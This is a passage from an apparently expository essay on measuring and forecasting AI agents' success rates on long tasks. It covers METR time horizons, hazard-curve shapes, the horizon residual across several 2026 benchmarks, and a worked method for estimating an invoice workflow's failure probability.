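The number of steps may also grow more slowly than human time. Suppose each doubling of human time adds only 52% more steps, perhaps because people spend much of a long task learning things the agent already knows. The number of steps is then proportional to $t^{0.6}$. If the agent has the same chance of failing at each step, its success rate follows exactly a Weibull curve with a $k$ of 0.6.

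Errors in the human times flatten the curve as well. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. If some "eight-hour" tasks really take two hours, agents will seem better at eight-hour tasks than they are. METR tried to correct for this by adding more noise to the data, measuring how the fitted curve changed, and extrapolating backward to estimate the curve without these errors. For Opus 4.6, the correction lowered the 50% horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes and raised the 80% horizon to 1 hour 16 minutes, which reduced their ratio from 10 to 6. METR regards these corrections as very uncertain, but they suggest that part of the widening gap in the first table came from measurement error.

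Finally, agents sometimes fail trivial tasks, which makes the fitted curve shallower. METR tested this effect by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. The ratio between them became a little over 4, not far from the 3.1 that a constant hazard predicts. A shape well below 1 may therefore reflect occasional failures on very short tasks more than how agents perform hours into long ones.

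#### What repeated runs show

Repeated attempts at the same task are better evidence of the cause than the shape of the curve is. METR reports GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 passed about a third of these tasks on every attempt, failed about a third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest.

GPT-5's six runs of the same task all passed or all failed about two-thirds of the time. If failure occurred at random during each run, as in Ord's model, GPT-5 would have a 40–63% chance of passing each of these tasks, and all six runs would agree only 3–7% of the time.

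Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all 26 models in METR's data. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. If runs were independent and the time a human needs for a task determined the success rate, that share would have been about 60%, which is already high because many tasks are far too easy or too hard for a given model.

So a good part of the uncertainty is about which tasks an agent can do, and less is about luck within a run. If a workflow takes a human two hours, an agent with a two-hour horizon won't necessarily complete it half the time. It may well complete it nearly always or almost never, and a few trial runs will often show which. But they won't show how close to 100% a high success rate is, since six successes in a row are still compatible with a true rate of about 61%.

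### Human time as a measure of difficulty

Jacob Hilton's *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers an explanation for why success falls with task length that doesn't assume a chain of independent failures. A longer task has more subtasks, so it is more likely to contain a very hard one. As a rough approximation, Hilton assumes that the agent succeeds if it can handle the hardest subtask.

The model works like a contest. The task draws $n_T$ random numbers, one for the difficulty of each subtask, and the agent draws $n_M$ random numbers from the same distribution. The agent succeeds if the highest number overall is one of its own. Since every number has an equal chance of being the highest,

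$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{n_M}{n_M+n_T}$$

The Bradley–Terry model of games such as chess has the same form, with each player's strength in place of the number of draws. If $n_T$ is proportional to human time, the formula becomes METR's logistic curve with a $\beta$ of 1. An agent with a two-hour 50% horizon would then complete 2/(2 + 4), or 33%, of four-hour tasks, and its 99% horizon would be 1/99 of its 50% horizon.

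Hilton checked the prediction against METR's fits for 14 models. The values of $\beta$ ranged from 0.71 to 1.13, and most were a little below 1, as they would be if errors in the human times flattened the curve. The human value was lower, at 0.56. By the same calculation, GPT-5's horizons imply a $\beta$ of about 0.8 and Opus 4.6's about 0.6, so the prediction has been less accurate for later models.

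The repeated runs fit Hilton's kind of explanation better than Ord's, though they don't match his exact figures. If the task's numbers stay fixed between runs and the agent draws new ones each time, six runs of a task at the agent's horizon would all succeed or all fail 29% of the time. This is well above the 3% expected from independent coin tosses, but less than half the rate METR saw.

Ord replied that comparing only the highest numbers was strange, and that it would be more natural to have the agent face subtasks of varying difficulty one after another. Hilton thinks neither model is complete. The constant-hazard model leaves out recovery from small errors, and his own leaves out failures on subtasks easier than the hardest one. A model with both features would probably be better, but he doubts there is enough data to estimate its extra parameters.

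Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty from all the models' results, then fitted a flexible curve relating it to human time. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves also predicted held-out results better than the logistic baseline on all 12 measures.

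Outside software, the time a task takes people may be an even weaker predictor of agent success. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier work that found a low correlation between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks and across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. An operator forecasting performance on invoices or customer complaints should first check whether the agent fails more often on jobs that take people longer.

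### Can success fall faster than a constant hazard predicts?

Two experiments described earlier seem to contradict a $k$ below 1. Errors became more common in later steps of both the running-total task of Sinha and colleagues and the runs that continued past step 200, so the chance of completing a long sequence fell faster than it would at a constant error rate.

These experiments measure length by the number of turns or steps within a run, and in the running-total task every turn is equally hard. METR instead compares different tasks by how long they take a human, and it doesn't count repetition as length. It treats 1,000 one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because different people could solve them in parallel. If an agent slowly got worse over 1,000 similar problems, the decline wouldn't show up in METR's curve.

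The choice of unit can determine whether the hazard rises or falls in the same data. Suppose an agent's $k$ is 0.6 in human time, so its hazard falls, and the number of required steps grows with the square root of human time, so a task four times as long has twice as many steps. The shape in steps is then 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, so the hazard per step rises. If a task has twice as many steps as one the agent completes half the time, the agent succeeds 20% of the time, less than the 25% that a constant hazard predicts. If the task instead takes twice the human time, the agent succeeds 35% of the time, more than the 25% predicted.

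A claim that success falls "faster than exponentially" means little unless we know how task length is measured. To test whether an agent gets worse as it works, a researcher would have to lengthen a task by adding equally difficult steps and record where each run goes wrong.

### How long a task can an agent complete 99% of the time?

Many workflows need far more than 50% reliability, and for these the choice of curve matters most. GPT-5 makes a convenient example because METR published both of its horizons. A constant-hazard curve can match only the 50% horizon, while the other two curves in this table match the 80% horizon as well:

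| Curve | 99% horizon | Success on a 23-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 2 minutes | 0.1% |
| Weibull ($k$ = 0.67) | 14 seconds | 4% |
| Logistic ($\beta$ = 0.81) | 29 seconds | 13% |

The Weibull and logistic curves agree exactly at 50% and 80% success, but differ by a factor of two at 99% and a factor of three on very long tasks. The gap can be much larger when each curve is fitted to all the data. In one comparison by Ord, the Weibull 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic one.

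The data don't settle which curve to use. In METR's tests on held-out groups of tasks, the Weibull and most of the logistic versions predicted about equally well. A logistic curve with the same steepness for every model predicted best, which suggests that differences in steepness between models are mostly noise. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before seeing the data, but he concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

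METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them hard to design and to time people on. A few broken tasks could also ruin the result. If 1% of the tasks had a faulty scoring program that rejected every answer, a perfect agent would only just reach 99%.

An agent may also be unable to reach some levels of reliability, however short the task. One of METR's alternative curves multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995, so the agent always has at least a 0.5% chance of failing. METR based this figure loosely on human reliability research that put failure rates on trivial tasks between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100. Under this curve, an agent has a 99% horizon but no 99.9% horizon, because it fails even one-second tasks too often.

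The uncertainty also affects forecasts of when agents will become reliable enough for a given job. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months and $k$ stays the same, the 99% horizon will reach any given length about 22 months after the 50% horizon with a constant hazard, or about 37 months after it with a $k$ of 0.6.

An operator with one workflow can avoid most of this by counting its failures directly. By the earlier $3/n$ rule, 300 runs without a failure would rule out a failure rate above 1%, whatever the shape of the curve.

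## Do stage success rates predict success on the whole task?

Running a whole workflow hundreds of times can be slow and expensive, so an operator may prefer to test each stage separately and multiply the success rates. This works only if the product is close to the success rate of full runs. An operator can check this directly with a matched experiment, in which the same agent attempts the stages one at a time and then the whole task.

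### The horizon residual

Peng and colleagues summarize such an experiment with the horizon residual, the natural logarithm of predicted success divided by observed success:

$$\Gamma = \ln\frac{P_{\text{predicted}}}{P_{\text{observed}}}$$

Suppose an agent completes each of four repairs 80% of the time when it starts from a clean state. The predicted chance of completing all four is $0.8^4$, or about 41%. If the agent completes all four in only 10% of full runs, the residual is $\ln(0.41/0.10)$, or 1.41, and the agent succeeds about a quarter as often as predicted.

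The residual is positive when full runs succeed less often than predicted and negative when they succeed more often. At 0.69 the agent succeeds half as often as predicted, and at −0.69 twice as often. A residual near zero means the prediction and the result agree, as far as we can tell from the data.

If the operator can check each stage during the full runs, the residual splits into one term per stage:

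$$\Gamma = \sum_i \ln\frac{q_i}{r_i}$$

Here $q_i$ is the success rate at stage $i$ in separate tests, and $r_i$ is the rate at the same stage in full runs that passed all earlier stages. In the example, the four repairs might succeed 65%, 49%, 44% and 72% of the time in full runs, which gives terms of about 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1. The third repair has the largest shortfall, but an earlier stage may be the cause. For instance, an edit during the first repair may have broken something the third one needs.

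The residual therefore doesn't identify a cause. Damaged files, a distracting transcript and a forgotten goal could all produce a residual of 1.41. The way the operator counts retries can also produce a positive residual, even when none of these problems occurs. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives an example with two independent stages that each succeed half the time, with two attempts allowed. Tested separately, the agent passes each stage within two attempts 75% of the time, so the product is 56%. If a single attempt has to pass both stages, the agent succeeds within two attempts only 44% of the time. The residual is 0.25, although neither stage is harder.

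Separate tests may also give the agent a larger total budget. An agent that gets ten minutes for each of four stages has an advantage over one that gets ten minutes for the whole task.

Stage success rates from full runs can mislead because some runs never reach the stage. In the security tasks of *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash appeared to be bad at reusing information it had found earlier, mostly because it had not got far enough to have anything to reuse. An operator who divided successes at that stage by all runs, rather than only the runs that reached it, would count the earlier failures twice.

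#### Correlation and the sign

As the THERP calculation showed, positive dependence between steps raises whole-task success, so it makes the residual negative. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) argues the opposite, but a two-step example shows the mistake. Suppose each step fails in 5% of runs and both fail in 1%, four times as often as if the steps were independent. At least one step then fails in 9% of runs, so the agent succeeds in 91%, compared with 90.25% for independent steps. The paper's formula gives an upper limit of 89.8% for the success rate. Its argument starts from the fact that correlation makes the number of failures vary more between runs, but if the average stays the same, more variation usually means more runs with no failures.

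A positive residual needs something else, such as stages that become harder in full runs or, less commonly, failures that avoid one another.

#### How precise is it?

Peng and colleagues give an approximate variance for the residual, where $m_i$ is the number of separate tests of stage $i$ and $m_0$ is the number of full runs:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\Gamma) \approx \sum_i \frac{1-q_i}{m_i q_i} + \frac{1-P_{\text{observed}}}{m_0 P_{\text{observed}}}$$

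With 100 tests of each repair and 100 full runs, the 95% range for the residual of 1.41 is roughly 0.8 to 2.0. Nine-tenths of the variance comes from the full runs, because only ten of them succeeded. The formula assumes independent trials, so the true uncertainty is usually larger when runs share tasks.

We learn very little from comparing predicted and actual success rates if an agent never completes the task. Peng and colleagues cite SlopCodeBench, in which no agent completed any of 36 programming problems. That result is consistent with a correct prediction of 1% success, but also with earlier steps doing serious damage.

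### Chains of API requests

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) reports a large matched experiment at Postman, which makes software for working with APIs. They tested 19 models on 241 single subtasks and 226 chains of up to 20 subtasks, with five runs of each. The tasks take place in 13 "worlds", each a simulated set of online services with its own storyline.

Each task starts with a fault. In one, a nightly data request fails because its access token has expired, and the error message shows where to get a new one. The agent has to refresh the token, fetch the current reading, and report its value and reference number. To pass, the agent must obtain the right data through the right requests and enter it correctly on a structured answer card.

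The agents passed 92.9% of runs on single subtasks. On the 20-subtask chains they passed 60.9%, or 74.4% after Wan and colleagues excluded two worlds in which no model passed. For the nine remaining worlds, multiplying the subtask success rates predicts 41.4%. The residual is $\ln(0.414/0.744)$, or −0.59, so the agents succeeded about 1.8 times as often as predicted.

Wan and colleagues calculated the prediction separately for each model and world before averaging, so differences between models and between worlds can't explain the remaining gap. Raising the overall success rate of 92.9% to the 20th power instead would give only 23%, although that rate also includes subtasks from the worlds they set aside. On chains of two subtasks, the prediction and the result agreed to within a tenth of a percentage point, but only because large differences between the two in individual worlds canceled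 out.

#### Did the agents have to complete all 20 subtasks?

Wan and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. One is that the grader checks only the final subtask and the earlier steps that later ones depend on, so an agent can pass without completing every subtask. Successful runs made a median of 14 tool calls, fewer than one per subtask.

This could account for the entire gap. A predicted success rate of 41.4% over 20 stages corresponds to about 95.7% per stage, and seven independent stages at that rate would all succeed about 74% of the time. If a typical chain requires seven stages instead of 20, the residual is close to zero.

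The other explanation is correlated competence, meaning that a model that handles the early subtasks in a world tends to handle the later ones too. Failures cluster in two of the nine worlds, where the agents passed only 4% and 18% of the 20-subtask chains. Based on the published counts, they passed about 92% in the other seven, roughly the pass rate for a single subtask across the benchmark. The average prediction for those seven worlds can't have been above 53%, because the overall prediction was 41.4%.

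In 77% of the failed runs on these chains, the agent left the services in the correct state and failed only on the answer card, with a wrong value, a missing field or no card. Nearly all of these failures came from the same two worlds. This looks more like one difficult delivery step in each of those worlds than a small risk repeated 20 times.

The choice of worlds also favors a negative residual. Wan and colleagues excluded two worlds in which the grader checks intermediate steps that the instructions don't mention. A reference solution passes, so the tasks are possible, but nobody has determined whether the models failed because the instructions were incomplete or because the work was too hard. These worlds also had the strictest checks on earlier steps, so excluding them removes the chains that most resemble a workflow in which every stage counts toward the outcome.

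#### What level of dependence would explain the result?

Wan and colleagues don't use THERP, but their figures can be put into its dependence equation. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of its single-subtask runs and 72.7% of its runs on all eleven 20-subtask chains. If each subtask depends only on the one before it, then

$$0.727 = 0.949 \times [a + (1-a) \times 0.949]^{19}$$

The bracket must equal about 0.986, so $a$ is about 0.73. That is well above THERP's high dependence (0.5) and below complete dependence (1).

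The estimate of $a$ is very uncertain. The 90% confidence interval for GPT-5.5's chain success rate runs from 45.5% to 90.9%, which gives $a$ between 0.26 and 0.96. Leaving out the two chains that no model passed raises the success rate to 88.9% and $a$ to 0.93. The interval is wide because there are only eleven chains, and testing more models doesn't narrow it much. Postman's *APIFlow-Bench 1.0 Leaderboard* has since grown to 24 models, but they attempt the same eleven chains.

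The equation also assumes that all 20 subtasks are required. If only six were, GPT-5.5 would pass 73% of chains even with no dependence between subtasks. The fitted dependence value of 0.73 is also inaccurate at other lengths. It predicts 84% success on ten-subtask chains and 78% on 15-subtask chains, but GPT-5.5 passed 75.0% and 72.7%, so its success hardly fell between ten subtasks and 20. An operator shouldn't apply the fitted value to another workflow.

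#### What the repeated runs add

As in METR's data, repeated runs of the same task tended to pass or fail together. GPT-5.4-mini passed 68.5% of its runs across the benchmark. If each run had passed independently with that probability, the model would have passed all five runs on 15% of tasks and failed all five on 0.3%. It actually passed all five on 42.2% of tasks. It failed all five on at least 7.7%, since no model passed more than 92.3% of tasks even once.

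The best models were even more consistent. Their rates for passing all five runs were only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points below their single-run rates. GPT-5.5 passed 87.8% of all runs. If its runs had been independent, its rate for passing all five would have been about 36 points lower than its single-run rate.

This is the effect of shared difficulty across repeated runs of one task, not across successive stages within a run. But it helps to choose between the two explanations for the gap on long chains. If a model nearly always passes or nearly always fails a given subtask, the result varies too little between runs to correlate much with results on other subtasks. A chain that requires a subtask the model always fails can't succeed. When the best models complete chains more often than the product of their subtask success rates predicts, the likelier reasons are that the grader didn't require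 the subtasks they fail, or that those subtasks became easier inside the chain.

### Fixing bugs in code the agent has already changed

*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) tested the opposite possibility, that an agent's earlier work makes later stages harder. The researchers assembled 304 real bugs from 54 Python projects into 100 chains. Nearly every chain has three bugs, which affect overlapping files, functions or classes. Seven models attempted each chain with three ways of managing their context.

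The agent's average success rate per bug was 58.9% when it started each bug from a corrected repository, which contained the human developers' fixes for all the earlier bugs. The rate was 36.5% when the agent started from the repository as its own earlier fixes had left it. Every combination of model and context management did worse when the agent built on its own fixes.

When the agents built on their own earlier changes, they fixed 56% of first bugs, 35% of second bugs and 22% of third bugs. When they started from corrected repositories, the rates were about 55%, 63% and 65%, so the later bugs weren't harder in themselves.

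Success on whole chains fell much less, from 20.0% to 17.0%. The 20.0% is the share of chains in which the agent fixed every bug when it started each one from a corrected repository. Because those were separate runs, this figure is already an independent-step prediction, combined within each chain as it should be. Two other predictions come from multiplying the average success rates for first, second and third bugs, separately for each model:

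| Stage success rates | Predicted whole-chain success | Residual (observed: 17.0%) |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected repository, combined within each chain | 20.0% | +0.16 |
| Corrected repository, averaged over chains and then multiplied | 23% | +0.3 |
| Agent's own repository, averaged over chains and then multiplied | 4.5% | −1.3 |

Multiplying stage success rates can overestimate or underestimate success on the whole task, depending on where the rates were measured. The prediction is somewhat too high with rates from corrected repositories, as expected if errors damage later work. It is far too low with rates from the agent's own repository, because most of the damage affects runs that have already failed. The agents fixed all three bugs in 17% of runs and the third bug in 22%, so they had also fixed the first two in roughly three-quarters of the runs where they fixed the third. After at least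 one earlier failure, they fixed the third bug at most about 10% of the time.

An operator who saw only the fall from 58.9% to 36.5% might therefore expect whole-task success to fall much further than it does. The damage matters more when the operator values partial results or has to clean up the repository afterward.

Averaging over chains before multiplying usually lowers a prediction, but here it raised the figure from 20% to 23%. One likely reason is how Jin and colleagues selected the chains. They kept a chain only if another model, Qwen3.7-Max, fixed more than half of its bugs when starting from corrected repositories. This removed chains in which most of the bugs were too hard, so failures clustered less than they would in ordinary work. Difficulty shared by the stages of a job would probably have a larger effect in an unselected set of jobs.

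The positive residual is small, and the evidence for it is modest. Whole-chain success fell in 17 of the 21 combinations of model and context management, rose in two and stayed the same in two, but all 21 used the same 100 chains. The per-bug figures also have an unexplained inconsistency. The main results show a fall of 22 points, but when the paper's appendix breaks them down by source dataset, no group falls by more than 11 points.

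#### How earlier fixes cause later failures

Jin and colleagues looked at 663 failures on second and third bugs in runs that kept the full transcript of the current bug. In 318 of them (48%), the same model had fixed the bug when it started from a corrected repository. They attribute all 318 failures to the agent's earlier changes. Some were probably due to chance, because an agent can fail to fix a bug on one attempt and succeed on another with the same repository.

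When Jin and colleagues could trace a failure to one shared file, the cause was too little editing about nine times as often as too much. In one case, the developers' fix changed five files, but the agent edited only the two named in the bug report. Its later fix was correct, but a test failed because the other three files were still out of date. In another case, the agent rewrote three unrelated files, and all eight tests for a later bug failed.

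Letting the agent keep its conversation from one bug to the next barely changed the average (from 36.5% to 36.9%), since a longer memory doesn't repair the files. Replacing old history with summaries made the decline steeper, as did having a second model edit the files.

Some of these failures aren't the agent's fault. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that some tests check for details that the bug reports don't mention, so an agent could fix an earlier bug exactly as described and still leave out something a later test requires.

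### Building software in milestones

In *SWE-Milestone*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) report an even larger fall over longer sequences. They reconstructed the development of seven open-source projects as 98 milestones, with between 9 and 23 per project. Agents scored over 80% when they attempted milestones separately, starting each from a correct version of the code. When they built each project continuously, the best average score was 38.03%, from Claude Opus 4.6. On scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. Newer models have since replaced both Claude models.

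Each of these scores is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, not a success rate. Recall is the share of the required new tests that pass, and precision falls when the agent breaks tests that used to pass. If an agent fixes $F$ tests and breaks $B$, its precision is $(F+1)/(F+B+1)$. An average milestone has about 17 tests to fix and 6,218 to keep working. An agent that fixes all 17 but breaks 100 of the others has a precision of 18/118, or 15%, and a score of 26%, even though it has built the whole feature and more than 98% of the old tests still pass.

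We can't calculate the horizon residual from these figures, because Deng and colleagues don't report how often an agent completed every milestone in a project. Even if an 80% score meant an 80% chance of completing each milestone, the independent-step prediction of success would be 13% for the project with 9 milestones and 0.6% for the one with 23. It would then not be very surprising for all seven projects to fail.

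Independent errors make it less likely that every milestone succeeds, but they don't lower the average score per milestone, which should have stayed near 80%. It fell, so the agents' earlier work must have affected the later results.

Deng and colleagues measured recall and precision separately. Recall kept growing almost steadily as the projects advanced, so the agents could still build new features. Precision leveled off because the agents didn't repair what they had broken. One unrepaired fault can lower the score at many later milestones, so part of the decline comes from old errors being counted again. In continuous work, the agents fully completed at most 13.37% of milestones, mostly early ones with few dependencies.

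### Other matched tests

Few experiments fully test whether stage success rates predict success on the whole task. In their review, Peng and colleagues found no study that measured success on matched stages, combined the results into a prediction, ran the whole task and then tested possible causes. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,547 papers on long tasks and lists as an open question whether any general theory can predict how reliably agents complete them.

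Short tasks can also have positive residuals, even when no files are damaged. *AgentCoMa* (2025) uses questions that combine one step of everyday reasoning with one of arithmetic. Models solved the separate steps about 80% of the time but answered only 51% of the combined questions correctly. If two steps each succeed 80% of the time, both succeed at least 60% of the time, however the steps depend on each other, so combining them must have made them harder. In about three-quarters of the failures, the model could solve both steps separately. People did about as well on the combined questions as on the separate steps.

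The phone-operating agents in *Atomic-to-Compositional Generalization for Mobile Agents with A New Benchmark and Scheduling System* (2025) also did notably better when given one subtask at a time. But the researchers had worked out the best subtasks in advance and carried the necessary information between them, so the separate tests didn't require the agents to do either.

The models in both 2025 studies are now old, and later ones may combine steps better.

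### Why the results point in different directions

The three main experiments differ in several ways that could affect the sign of the residual:

| | Wan and colleagues | Jin and colleagues | Deng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stages in the task | 20 | Mostly 3 | 9 to 23 |
| Needed for whole-task success | Final subtask and some earlier steps | Every bug fixed | Not reported |
| Links between stages | Sparse | Overlapping code | 109 dependencies among 98 milestones |
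| Chance to notice errors | Accurate hints in error messages | Next bug arrives even if the last fix failed | Agent can run tests but can't resubmit a milestone |
| Residual | −0.59 | +0.16 | Can't be calculated |

How the task is graded has the clearest effect. Multiplying the success rates of 20 stages gives too low a prediction if the agent can skip some of them. The bug chains are closer to what the independent-step prediction assumes, because every bug counts.

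A mistake can do more harm when later stages depend on the stage where it occurs. Wan and colleagues deliberately made few subtasks depend on earlier ones, so an error in one often doesn't affect the others. Jin and colleagues chose bugs in overlapping code, where a missing change is likely to matter later. Real workflows can be either kind. Processing a batch of unrelated invoices is more like the API chains, while preparing one set of accounts from those invoices is more like the bug chains.

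The agents also had different chances to recover. In the API tasks, every obstacle is documented or produces a truthful error message, and the agent can try again within the same run. An agent that leaves out three files while fixing a bug may get no warning until a later test fails, and it may never see that test.

Repeated runs of the same task give more direct evidence that one error leads to another. Wang and colleagues cite an analysis of the tool-use benchmark Toolathlon that compares runs of the same model on the same task. After a tool call that departed from the usual route, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart too. Differences in task difficulty can't explain this. But departing from the usual route isn't always an error, so the figure isn't a value for THERP's $a$.

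The shortfall may also grow with the length of the chain. The bug chains have only two points at which one fix can affect the next. If the shortfall at those points recurred at every later bug, an agent would complete a 20-bug chain only about a fifth as often as predicted. Nobody has tested chains that long, because Jin and colleagues found none with more than five bugs in the existing datasets.

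The uncertainty about grading should be easier to resolve for the API chains. Wan and colleagues have published all 44,362 transcripts, so researchers could identify the subtasks that each chain's grader requires and multiply only those subtasks' success rates. If the new prediction came close to 74%, the grading would explain the gap. If it stayed well below 74%, the agents would have to be doing better on those subtasks inside a chain than separately, or their failures would have to cluster in the same runs.

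## How would one estimate the failure probability of a particular agent workflow?

Suppose a company wants an agent to reconcile its supplier invoices in batches (all figures here are invented). The job has 12 stages, including reading the invoices, finding each supplier's record, matching invoice lines to purchase orders, deciding how to treat discrepancies, and posting the results to the accounts. In tests, the agent passes each of ten stages 99% of the time, but passes each of the other two, matching lines and treating discrepancies, only 90% of the time.

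If the stages fail independently, the agent reconciles a whole batch correctly with probability

$$0.99^{10} \times 0.90^2 \approx 0.73$$

The company then adds a check after each of the two weak stages. The check catches 60% of the errors and the agent repairs them, so the failure rate at each weak stage falls from 10% to 4%:

$$0.99^{10} \times 0.96^2 \approx 0.83$$

Nobody has shown that the stages fail independently. However their failures are related, the probability that the whole batch succeeds is at least 82%, because the stages' failure rates sum to 18%, and at most 96%, which is the success rate of the weakest stage.

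| Estimate | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| 73% | Every stage is required, the stages fail independently and as often as in the tests, and nobody repairs an error |
| 83% | The same, except that the check always runs, catches 60% of errors at the weak stages and never harms correct work, and the agent repairs everything it catches |
| 82% to 96% | Every stage is required and fails as often in full runs as in the tests, with any dependence between stages |

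Dependence between the stages could raise the 83% success probability by 13 points but lower it by only one, so the operator should worry less about whether the stages are independent than about whether the stage tests are realistic.

The estimate also depends on how well the check and the repairs work. If the agent repairs only 80% of the errors that the check catches, whole-batch success is 81%. If the repairs are perfect but the check also rejects 5% of correct work, and the agent spoils half of that work, success is 79%. The operator can avoid guessing these rates by testing each weak stage and its check as one unit.

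### Measuring the stages

Before testing, the operator freezes the model version, prompts, tools, harness, checker and turn limits. Peng and colleagues treat all of these as part of the agent, because a different search tool or interface can change how hard a stage is. The estimate should also include failures caused by the harness or the model provider, so the tests have to run through the same software as the real work.

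The next step is to define success. Wang and colleagues describe a task by its goal, the conditions that must hold throughout, the actions the agent may take, and its budget. This distinguishes between completing a task, completing it within the rules, and stopping safely. An invoice agent that gets the totals right but edits a supplier's bank details has failed. One that hands an unreadable invoice to a clerk has stopped safely, and the operator should count such cases separately. If the agent hands over 5% of batches, counting them as failures rather than successes raises the estimated failure probability by five percentage points.

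Each stage test also needs a starting point. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) describes two options: the tester can write a correct solution to the earlier stages, or save the state from a run in which the agent passed them. Saved states are better for forecasting because they include the agent's untidy files and any flaws that the earlier tests missed. The operator should normally keep the agent's history too, because a fresh context makes the stage easier than it will be in real use.

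Saved states can be hard to collect for the late stages of a difficult task because, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out, runs without an earlier failure become rare as tasks get longer. The invoice agent should reach its last stage without a failure in about 84% of runs, so this isn't a problem there. But an agent with a 70% chance of passing each stage would get through the first 11 in only 2% of runs.

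The batches should come from the company's real mix of work. Within that mix, the operator can vary conditions, for example by randomly assigning scanned or digital copies of the same invoices, and estimate the effects by regression. Recording the type of batch also helps. Suppose 20% of batches involve foreign currency and, with the check in place, the agent passes each weak stage 99% of the time on ordinary batches but 84% on foreign ones. The average is still 96%. Multiplying the stage probabilities within each type gives 89% success on ordinary batches and 64% on foreign ones, or 84% overall.

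### Predicting longer chains

Testing each stage separately misses any effect of one stage handing its work to the next. The operator therefore also runs chains of two to four stages without resetting anything in between, and compares each chain's success rate with the product of its stages' success rates.

Published advice conflicts on whether to adjust the product up or down. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) recommends planning for less success than a constant error rate per step implies, because the error rate rises during a run. But in the simulated household tasks of ALFWorld, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* found that the product of average step success rates was too low at every length beyond a few steps, for both models tested. Both findings could be right for their own tasks, so a general safety margin can't replace measuring the chains.

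If four-stage chains from every part of the invoice workflow succeed 3% less often than predicted, the agent loses about 1% at each of the three handovers. The full workflow has 11 handovers, so the same loss at each gives a predicted success rate of $0.83 \times 0.99^{11}$, or about 75%. If only one handover in the workflow lowers the success rate, and it does so by 3%, the prediction is 81%. Telling these cases apart takes many runs. Even with exact stage rates, measuring a 3% loss to within 1.5 points takes more than a thousand short chains.

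The operator writes down the predictions before running anything longer, then tries them on eight-stage chains and on full runs, neither of which went into the fitting. With 400 tests of each stage and 400 full runs, sampling error is about five percentage points either way, so the full runs can distinguish these results:

| Success in full runs | What follows |
|---|---|
| About 83% | The independent-step prediction survives, and a 1% loss at every handover is ruled out |
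| About 75% | Independence alone can't be the problem, because 75% is below the 82% limit; the stages fail more often in full runs, as the handover model predicts |
| About 92% | Independence is wrong; failures fall in the same batches, or the agent can succeed without passing every stage |
| About 60% | Both models are wrong, and something builds up that the short chains were too short to show |

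Confirming the independent-step model requires checking where failures occur as well as how often. The model predicts that about 44% of stage failures will occur at the two weak stages (8 of the 18 points). If full runs succeed 83% of the time but nearly all the failures occur when the agent posts the results, the predicted total was right by luck and will probably be wrong after the next change to the workflow.

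Højmark and colleagues did such a test on ten tasks, mostly from GAIA, with GPT-4o and an older model. They ran each full task 100 times and each stage 100 times, starting stages from runs that had passed the previous one. When a full run counted as a success only if the agent submitted every intermediate value correctly and in order, nine of the ten true success rates fell within the prediction's 97.5% interval. When only the final answer counted, seven fell outside it, and the predictions were consistently too low. The agents had found valid routes that skipped or reordered stages, which may also explain the API chains described earlier. If the company cares only about the final accounts, the operator should multiply only the success rates of stages that the agent can't bypass.

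### How many tests?

The uncertainty in the prediction is the stage part of the variance formula for the horizon residual, where $q_i$ is the success rate at stage $i$ and $m_i$ the number of tests:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\ln \hat{P}) \approx \sum_i \frac{1-q_i}{m_i q_i}$$

With 100 tests of each stage, the invoice prediction of 83% has a standard error of about 4.3% and a 95% range of 77% to 91%. With 400 tests of each stage, the range narrows to 80% to 87%. These ranges cover only sampling error in the stage rates, not any additional loss at the handovers.

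Weak stages contribute more to the sum, so they should get more tests. When all stages take the same effort to test, the best number of tests for each is proportional to $\sqrt{(1-q_i)/q_i}$. With 1,200 tests in total, each weak stage gets about 173 and each of the others about 85. This reduces the variance by only about 10% compared with testing every stage equally. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling* (2025) found a similar benefit in a different problem, predicting the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds. Allocating more of a fixed budget to the harder problems gave better predictions than dividing it evenly.

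If a stage never fails in the tests, the formula gives it a failure rate of zero with no uncertainty. But a stage with a true success rate of 99% has a 37% chance of passing 100 tests in a row, and after 100 passes a failure rate of up to about 3% is still plausible. The operator should decide in advance how to handle stages with no observed failures.

#### Supporting a very low failure rate

By the $3/n$ rule, an operator needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.1%. If one trial fails, the operator needs about 4,700.

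Splitting the workflow into stages doesn't reduce this number. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a result by Bishop and Povyakalo that gives an upper limit on a system's failure rate when none of its parts has failed in testing. If the workflow needs every stage, the least-tested stage sets the limit. Three thousand clean tests of each of the 12 stages therefore support the same claim as 3,000 clean full runs. If the operator tests one stage only 300 times, the limit is 1%, however often the other stages have passed.

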